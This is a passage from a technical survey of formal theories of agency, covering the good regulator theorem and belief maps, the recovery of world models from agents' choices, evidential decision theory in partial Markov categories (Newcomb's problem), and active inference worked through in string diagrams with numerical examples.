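The same four researchers then found a simpler theorem that doesn't require the agent to see everything or to stop using its input. In Virgo and colleagues' setting, the agent and the environment are both deterministic. An agent in state x takes action r(x), and moves to state u(x, s) when it receives input s. An environment in state y responds to action a by moving to a new state y′ and sending the agent an input s, which we write as (y′, s) = e(y, a).

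An observer chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y) that count as acceptable. A good set can describe the temperature of a room or an animal's own body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R, called a regulating set, that the combined system never leaves once it has entered.

A belief in this theory is a set of environment states that the agent considers possible. Suppose that the agent believes the environment is in a set B, takes the action a and receives the input s. The possible new states are then

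update(B, a, s) = {y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B}.

A belief map ψ is consistent if, for every x and s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

The agent may forget, because the new belief can include states that the evidence rules out. The new belief can't exclude a state that is still possible.

The observer also needs a map φ that gives, for each agent state x, the environment states in which the agent's goal is met. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a subjective good regulator if its beliefs always imply that its goal is met (ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x) and at least one of its states has a non-empty belief.

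Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator with the sets G and R if and only if it is a subjective good regulator whose model is the environment itself, with

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R} and φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}.

The proof translates each requirement on R into a requirement on ψ:

1. The system never leaves R. This means that for every (x, y) in R, the next pair (u(x, s), y′) is also in R, where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).
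2. By the definition of ψ, this is the same as requiring that whenever y is in ψ(x), y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)).
3. For fixed x and s, all the states y′ that arise in this way make up update(ψ(x), r(x), s). The second step therefore holds exactly when this set always lies inside ψ(u(x, s)), which is the condition for consistency.
4. R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty, and R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x.

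The proof is short because R and ψ contain the same information. R is a list of pairs, and ψ groups those pairs by agent state. The result depends mostly on the definitions, which make staying within bounds equivalent to updating beliefs consistently.

### The beliefs of a thermostat

Suppose a room's temperature is a whole number, which rises by 1 at each step when the heater is on and falls by 1 when it is off. After each step, a sensor turns the heater on if the temperature is 2 or below and off if it is 3 or above. From (on, 2), the temperature rises to 3 and the heater goes off. From (off, 3), it falls to 2 and the heater comes back on. A system that starts in the set {(on, 2), (off, 3)} therefore stays in it.

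If temperatures from 1 to 4 are acceptable, this is a regulating set. By the theorem, we can read "on" as the belief that the temperature is 2 and "off" as the belief that it is 3. The update is correct, since someone who believes the temperature is 2 and turns on the heater should next believe it is 3.

The thermostat also has other regulating sets, which lead to different beliefs:

| Regulating set | Belief when on | Belief when off |
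|---|---|---|
| (on, 2), (off, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| The same, with (on, 1) and (off, 4) | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| All of these, with (on, 3) and (off, 2) | 1, 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |

The last row is the largest possible set, since (on, 4) leads to a temperature of 5 and (off, 1) leads to 0. It also shows forgetting. When the heater is on, the belief that the temperature is 1, 2 or 3 becomes 2, 3 or 4 after a step of heating. If the sensor then detects 3 or above, only 3 and 4 remain possible. The heater turns off, and the belief for "off" includes 2 again, even though the reading ruled it out.

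The thermostat that was rewired to a cooling unit has no regulating set in its new room, because the temperature always leaves the acceptable range. But consistency depends only on the thermostat and the model we assign to it, so we can still read it as holding beliefs about a heated room. Suppose we use the beliefs in the last row while the room gets colder and the sensor keeps detecting 2 or below. After a step of supposed heating, this reading leaves 2 as the only possible temperature. A person who remembered this would expect 3 next and would notice that something was wrong. The thermostat has only two states, which can't store this information, so its belief returns to 1, 2 or 3 each time and no reading ever contradicts it.

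### Doorstops and detectives

A doorstop keeps a door open, so it can also be a good regulator. It has only one state, receives no inputs, and its action never varies. By the theorem, we can interpret it as having a model of the door and the people who push it, however complicated they are. This seems to count against the theorem, since nobody would explain what a doorstop does by its beliefs.

Virgo and colleagues reply that the doorstop's model is trivial. The doorstop's only belief is that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set, and this belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. Similarly, they say that the simple agents of artificial life have models, but that these may be trivial or nearly so. At the other extreme, a detective rules out suspects one by one and acts according to what earlier clues revealed. Virgo and colleagues expect the beliefs that the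 theorem assigns in this case to reflect what the detective actually knows.

This reply saves the theorem but weakens the slogan. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers of regulators should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this advice because a regulator's model can be trivial. They think the important thing is how closely an agent's states are intertwined with its environment, but they leave measuring this to later work. The theorem alone can't distinguish a detective from a system with a trivial model, such as a doorstop, much as a sufficiently flexible abstraction map can't distinguish the right algorithm for a neural network from a wrong one. The belief map does leave less freedom, because R fixes it completely. Once an observer has chosen R, anyone can check how much the beliefs vary from state to state.

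### What the observer supplies

The observer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set describes how it succeeds. Virgo and colleagues don't regard any of these as a property of the system alone. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An observer doesn't have to take this stance, but the regularities that make it possible are real.

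They also mention ways to reduce the observer's role. One is to study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set together, which they consider category theory well suited to do. Others are to score the choices numerically, or to take an organism's survival as its basic goal.

An observer who can't see inside the system has even more freedom. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) assume that a theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs but knows nothing about its internal states. The theorist may attribute to the system any imagined environment in which its behaviour is optimal. Each environment includes a success signal that the system never sees, and the system's goal is to make success happen at least once.

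Every system can be attributed goals and beliefs that make its behaviour optimal. For example, all behaviour is optimal in an environment where success is certain. For every deterministic system, there is also an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one, such as one where any departure from that behaviour destroys all chance of success. Random behaviour can never be uniquely optimal, because the deterministic behaviours that it mixes would do equally well. Thermostats, which some authors count as agents and others do not, are therefore no harder to describe in terms of goals and beliefs than any other deterministic system. Recognising agents from behaviour alone requires some further criterion.

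Goals also affect how the attributed beliefs change. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step, and a second success is worth nothing. If it succeeds, it enters a world where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters a world where only action B brings success. It can't tell the two worlds apart, so its best choice is B. The agent therefore acts as if it were certain to be in the second world, although the probability is only 10%. McGregor and colleagues call the general rule value-laden filtering. Under this rule, the attributed belief updates by Bayes' rule on both the inputs and the assumption that success hasn't happened yet. The rule can fail when the agent's memory is limited.

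*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) supplies the proofs. They use coinduction, which defines a process by its next output and the process it then becomes. This approach is close to the coalgebras that Erik Jenner proposed for abstraction.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework leaves out an important part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. Saying that a system believes it must act exactly as it does doesn't help explain its behavior. The framework also can't distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits in it is 49.

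### Where category theory helped

The good regulator theorem uses only sets and functions. Virgo and colleagues draw the combined system as a string diagram, but their proof doesn't depend on the diagram and uses no mathematics that Conant and Ashby lacked in 1970.

The categorical work contributed mainly to the definition. Interpretation maps grew out of Jacobs's diagrams for conjugate priors, and Baltieri and colleagues obtained beliefs without probabilities by using the same equation in another Markov category. The good regulator theorem later used a relaxed version of that equation that allows forgetting. It corrects Conant and Ashby's claim by replacing their notion of a model with one for which the claim is true. It also shows when we can consistently treat a machine as having beliefs, a question that can be stated without category theory.

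Virgo and colleagues describe extending the result to random systems as "not obvious", although they expect a possibilistic version to be straightforward. The extension would be automatic if the result held in every Markov category. The likely obstacle is forgetting, where different histories lead an agent to the same state. Suppose Bayes' rule gives a 0.9 probability of rain after one such history and 0.3 after another. A belief that is a set of possibilities can include everything either history allows, but a probabilistic belief would have to assign rain both 0.9 and 0.3. An average would depend on how often each history occurs, and therefore on the environment. The missing extension is a serious gap for the study of AI systems, which usually have to deal with chance.

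### Recovering a model from behaviour

Researchers who work on world models study a similar question without category theory. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model.

Levine presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes one version of this idea precise. The theorem concerns an agent that has a known goal and makes good decisions under many different interventions on its environment, provided it is told which intervention is in force. The agent's choices alone are then enough to recover an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects its goal. If the choices are optimal, the recovered causal graph and probabilities are exact, except in rare cases such as ties. The thermostat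 doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it fails when rewired.

The method finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. Suppose the first treatment cures 90% of patients if the variable is 1 and none otherwise, and the second cures 60% if it is 0 and none otherwise. We intervene to make the variable 1 with probability α. The two treatments are equally good when 0.9α = 0.6(1 − α), so an optimal agent switches at α = 0.4. Someone who knows only this switching point can infer that the first cure rate is 1.5 times the second. Further interventions provide more equations of this kind, until the equations determine the whole model.

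*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue sequences of goals. Its algorithm finds the agent's world model from its policy and goals, whereas planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a model. The algorithm repeatedly gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's choice shows which it treats as more likely to succeed. For example, the goals could be to make an action work at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or more than 30 times. Varying the number 30 reveals roughly how often the action works.

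Suppose that the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07 for an optimal agent and at most 0.1 for an agent half as successful as possible. If n is 10,001, even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals the probability to within about 0.02. But even an optimal agent's policy places no useful limit on the probabilities if the agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action.

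This theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions, although random agents yield less accurate models. This extends the approach without categories to the random systems that the good regulator theorem doesn't cover.

Richens and colleagues recover a model that must be close to the real environment, but they need an agent that succeeds at many goals, and their result doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the model internally. The good regulator theorem applies to an agent with a single goal and assigns a belief to each of its internal states, but the observer has to supply the model. Researchers could combine the two methods by recovering a model from an AI system's choices, then testing whether any interpretation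 map makes the system's internal states update consistently under that model. For a large neural network, this test would need the approximate version of the consistency equation, which is still missing.

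## Choosing actions: Newcomb's problem and active inference

An interpretation map assigns beliefs to a machine, but the rule for choosing the best action comes from elsewhere. Researchers have tried to express the choice itself in string diagrams using evidential decision theory, where an agent treats its action as evidence about the outcome, and active inference, where it treats a good outcome as evidence about its action. Both require conditioning, which Markov categories can express only in part.

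### Processes that can fail

Before rescaling, the outcomes that agree with an observation usually have a total probability below 1, which a Markov category doesn't allow. In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) therefore drop the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, so a process can fail with some probability. Their partial Markov categories keep copying, discarding and conditionals.

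They also add a comparator, which takes two values, outputs their common value if they are equal, and fails otherwise. Copying a value and then comparing the copies changes nothing. Comparing a wire with a fixed value, such as "wet", represents the observation that the variable has this value. Normalisation then rescales what is left:

n(f)(y | x) = f(y | x) / Σ_y′ f(y′ | x).

If f is certain to fail on some input, there is nothing to rescale, and the definition allows any result for that input.

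*Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. A governor pardons one of three prisoners, A, B or C, at random, and the other two will die. A asks the warden to name someone who will die. The warden never lies, never names A, and picks B or C at random if A has the pardon. The warden names B, and A concludes that A's own chance of a pardon has risen to 1/2.

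Comparing the warden's answer with "B" leaves the case where A has the pardon, with probability 1/6, and the case where C has it, with probability 1/3. These probabilities add up to 1/2, so normalising gives 1/3 for A, the same as before the warden answered, and 2/3 for C.

The puzzle also shows why it matters when we normalise. Di Lavore and colleagues prove that rescaling the early part of a calculation does no harm if we rescale again at the end:

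n(g ∘ f) = n(g ∘ n(f)).

Normalising a later part by itself can change the answer. The warden names B half the time if A has the pardon, and always if C has it. Normalising this step alone would change the probability of one half to 1, leading to A's mistaken conclusion that A and C are equally likely to have the pardon.

*Partializations of Markov categories* (2025) combines randomness with failure in another way. Di Lavore and colleagues explain that its processes compose differently, so that any chance of failure counts as certain failure. Flipping a coin and checking for heads would fail, because the coin might land tails. This suits processes that are undefined for some inputs, but it would make most observations useless.

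Continuous variables cause a different problem, because a continuous measurement has probability 0 of equalling any given number exactly, so the comparator leaves nothing to rescale. Di Lavore and colleagues solve this by adding new boxes, with their own rule, that only compare a variable with a fixed value. They prove that the conditionals of the original Markov category are enough to compute the normalised result. The new boxes are thus a notation for conditioning that also works where the ordinary comparator fails, and Bayes' theorem holds for them in every Markov category with conditionals.

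### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

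Under evidential decision theory, the best action is the one that would be the best news about the outcome. The agent calculates the expected payoff given each action:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Under causal decision theory, the best action is the one that causes the best outcome. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. If the box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the causal agent takes both.

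Defenders of evidential theory point out that agents who follow it usually leave with $1 million, while causal agents usually leave with $1,000. Defenders of causal theory reply that, whatever the boxes already contain, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

Di Lavore and Román draw the predictor and the agent as separate processes and use a comparator to require that the prediction match the action. Another process computes the payoff. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time, we can replace the comparator with a check that passes matching pairs with probability 0.99 and other pairs with probability 0.01. We assume both predictions are equally likely before the check. To evaluate taking one box, we compare the action wire with "one box" and normalise. The full box has weight 0.5 × 0.99 and the empty one 0.5 × 0.01, so the box is full with probability 0.99 and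 the expected payoff is $990,000.

### Observing an action and setting it

Di Lavore and Román leave a full comparison with causal decision theory to later work, but for Newcomb's problem we can use the surgery that defines interventions. Replacing the agent's process with the fixed action "one box" isn't enough to distinguish setting the action from observing it in this diagram. The check still makes a matching prediction more likely, so the answer is still $990,000.

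The causal answer requires a diagram that shows how the predictor manages to be right. For example, the agent's character could affect both the prediction and the action, as a patient's health affected both the supplement and recovery. Observing the action is then evidence about the prediction, but setting it is not. If half of all agents are one-boxers, the payoffs are:

| | One box | Two boxes |
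|---|---|---|
| Observing the action | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Setting the action | $500,000 | $501,000 |

When evaluating an action, an evidential theorist assumes that the link between prediction and action still holds. A causal theorist regards the link as a fact about how people usually behave, which no longer holds once the action is set independently of character.

The calculus computes both rows correctly but gives no reason to prefer either. No rule for redrawing diagrams turns an observation into an intervention, so choosing between them requires a philosophical argument. The diagrams do show that the evidential calculation requires no more than the joint distribution of prediction, action and payoff, while the causal calculation also requires the diagram's wiring.

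### Verdicts that depend on what the agent knows

Even an evidential agent's choice can depend on what the modeller includes in the model. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless. Di Lavore and Román give smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −1,000. A causal agent smokes. Because deciding to smoke is evidence of the gene, an evidential agent refrains if the cancer rate is higher among smokers than non-smokers by more than one in a thousand.

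In their diagram, the gene connects to the decision only through the desire. If the agent notices the desire before deciding, we can add this observation. By the cutting test, the decision then gives no further information about the gene, so the evidential agent smokes too. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

The same question arises in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Di Lavore and Román conclude that an evidential agent still takes one box, but their calculation conditions only on the action. If we also condition on the agent seeing the $1,000,000, and the predictor is sometimes wrong, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, so the evidential agent takes both. If the predictor is never wrong, taking both boxes after seeing it has probability 0, so normalisation doesn't determine the value of taking both.

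Di Lavore and Román's claim that the diagrams bring out hidden assumptions therefore holds up, but the modeller still has to decide which observations to include. The modeller also has to supply the payoffs, because the diagram contains a box that turns a situation and an action into a utility, and the formalism doesn't explain why an agent has that utility. The 2025 paper leaves out decision theory, although Di Lavore and colleagues mention Newcomb's problem as a puzzle whose answer depends on how people interpret unstated information.

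### Planning as inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and collaborators developed active inference, a theory of perception and action. In this theory, an agent has a generative model, a causal model of how hidden states of the world and the agent's actions produce its observations. The model can be wrong about the world. *Active Inference in String Diagrams* (Tull, Kleiner and Smithe, 2023) describes perception and planning as ways of updating this model.

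In perception, the agent uses an observation to update its beliefs about hidden states. In planning, it treats its own policy, or course of action, as a hidden variable too. It supposes that it will get the future it prefers and infers which policy it must be following.

The model begins with a distribution E over policies, which represents the agent's habits. A distribution C over future observations represents its preferences, with higher probabilities for more desirable futures. Given a present observation o, the plan assigns each policy π a probability proportional to

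E(π) × P(o | π) × Σ_f C(f) P(f | π, o).

The sum is the average of C over the futures that the policy is expected to produce. The agent can then draw a policy at random from the plan, so it usually picks one with a high score.

This reverses the evidential calculation, in which we fix an action and calculate the expected money. If C is proportional to the money won in Newcomb's problem, and the habits favour neither choice, the probability of each policy is proportional to its expected payoff. The agent takes one box with probability 0.99 if the policy affects the prediction in its model, and about 0.50 if it does not. No other variable affects the policy in this kind of model, so observing a policy and setting it are equivalent. The disagreement between evidential and causal theorists therefore becomes one about which model the agent should have.

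### Two ways to use a preference

An ordinary observation picks out one value, but a preference C usually spreads probability over several. There are at least two reasonable ways to update on such a preference. Pearl's rule treats C(f) as the probability that outcome f passes a check, and normalises once at the end. Jeffrey's rule draws an outcome from C, updates as if that outcome had occurred, and averages the results. Di Lavore and Román prove that the two rules agree for a definite observation in every partial Markov category with comparators.

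The rules can rank plans differently. Suppose an agent's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a warm room and 0.1 to a cold one. It can turn on the heater, which always makes the room warm, or open the window, which leaves the room warm on 90% of days, depending on the weather. Its habits favour neither action.

Under Pearl's rule, the heater scores 0.9 and the window scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the agent chooses the heater with probability 0.52. Under Jeffrey's rule, the window is certain given a cold room, which raises its overall probability to 0.53. Tull and colleagues use Pearl's rule and leave planning with Jeffrey's to later work.

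### Free energy

Exact updating requires sums over all hidden states, which are usually far too large to compute. In active inference, the agent instead minimises variational free energy. For a definite observation o and a candidate belief q about the hidden state s, this is

F(q) = Σ_s q(s) ln(q(s) / P(s, o)) = D(q ‖ P(s | o)) − ln P(o),

where D is the KL divergence. The second term, called surprise, doesn't depend on q. The divergence is 0 when q is the correct posterior, so minimising free energy is a way to approximate Bayes' rule.

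In the rain example, a wet reading has probability 0.41. Someone who correctly raises the probability of rain to 0.66 has a free energy of −ln 0.41 = 0.89, compared with 1.16 for someone who leaves it at 0.3.

Tull and colleagues show that this equivalence with Bayes' rule holds only for definite observations. For uncertain ones, minimising free energy gives an update rule that differs from both Pearl's and Jeffrey's. If a rain report puts 80% weight on "wet" and 20% on "dry", the probability of rain becomes 0.50 under Pearl's rule, 0.54 under Jeffrey's and 0.49 under the free energy rule.

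Planning uses a second quantity, expected free energy:

G(π) = Σ_s P(s | π) H(f | s) + D(P(f | π) ‖ C).

The first term is the uncertainty about future observations that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. The second measures how far the expected observations are from the preferred ones.

### The derivation in diagrams

The standard formula for a plan in active inference is

plan(π) ∝ E(π) e^(−F(π)) e^(−G(π)).

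According to Tull and colleagues, earlier justifications were mostly heuristic and treated G as part of the agent's prior over policies. They derive the formula from the diagram of the model instead:

1. Draw the habits as a box whose output splits into two copies. One is the plan's output, and the other feeds the processes that produce the present and future observations.
2. Attach the actual observation to the present wire and the preferences to the future wire, then normalise the whole diagram. This gives the exact plan under Pearl's rule.
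3. Slide boxes through the normalisation to separate the part about the present from the part about the future. The result is the product of three factors given above.
4. Replace P(o | π) with e^(−F(π)), and replace the average of C with e^(−G(π)).

The first three steps are exact. The replacement for P(o | π) is also exact if the observation is definite and the agent has found the correct posterior. The replacement for the average of C is much less reliable, as the heater and the window show.

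Once the agent knows the weather, it can predict the temperature for either policy, so the uncertainty term is 0. The window produces exactly the preferred distribution, so G = 0 and e^(−G) = 1. For the heater, e^(−G) = 0.9. The free energy formula therefore favours the window, but the exact plan it is supposed to approximate favours the heater.

For the window, e^(−G) is 1 and the exact average of C is 0.82, which contradicts Tull and colleagues' statement that e^(−G) is at most that average. They compare both numbers with a third, smaller number, here about 0.72, and this comparison can't show which of the two is larger. The diagrams show where each factor in the formula comes from, but not that the formula ranks policies in the same order as the exact plan.

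The formalism also takes the agent's preferences and habits as given. The preferences, C, play a similar role to the reward function in reinforcement learning, although researchers who study active inference often contrast the two approaches because active inference has no separate reward function. Minimising free energy determines how an agent acts on its preferences, and a different C would give it different goals without changing the theory.

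### Free energy across parts

Friston and others apply active inference to both whole brains and single neurons. This makes sense only if free energy at one level is related to free energy at the next. Tull and colleagues define free energy for open models, which have inputs and can serve as components of larger models. They report that a system can minimise the free energy of its whole model by minimising it within each component.

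The main reason is that a composite model's joint probability is the product of its components' probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Entropies of independent beliefs also add. Tull and colleagues draw logarithms as a special kind of box and prove these rules in diagrams. Minimising free energy locally still involves coordination, because neighbouring components share variables, and a belief that lowers one component's free energy can raise the next one's.

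This is the clearest gain from the categorical treatment of active inference. Standard models are closed, meaning they have no inputs, so the free energy of a component has no obvious meaning without a further definition. The additivity itself is a familiar property of logarithms.

### Agents whose interface can change

In these models, an agent's possible actions and observations never change. In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) argues that current versions of active inference have no standard way to model such a change, as when someone gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car.

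Smithe represents an agent's interface as a polynomial, such as y² + y³. Each term stands for a situation the agent can observe, and its exponent is the number of actions available there. For example, someone standing beside a bicycle could get on or walk away, which gives y². Someone riding it could pedal, steer or brake, which gives y³. An ordinary model with a fixed set of actions has the same exponent in every term.

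Maps between polynomials describe how to connect systems. They send outputs in one direction and inputs in the other, and the inputs can depend on the current situation. The possible connections between two interfaces also form an interface. An agent with that interface can rewire other systems as it runs, which is how Smithe proposes to model agents that manage other agents.

Smithe also proposes to write policies as programs that a computer can check, and goals as logical formulas whose truth depends on the agent's situation. A high-level agent could then pass a precise goal to the agents below it, and designers could allow a goal only after certifying that it is safe within stated bounds. The work is still in progress, and the paper sketches the mathematics without building such an agent. The logic would let designers state a goal exactly and check whether an agent has met it, but they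 would still have to choose the goal.
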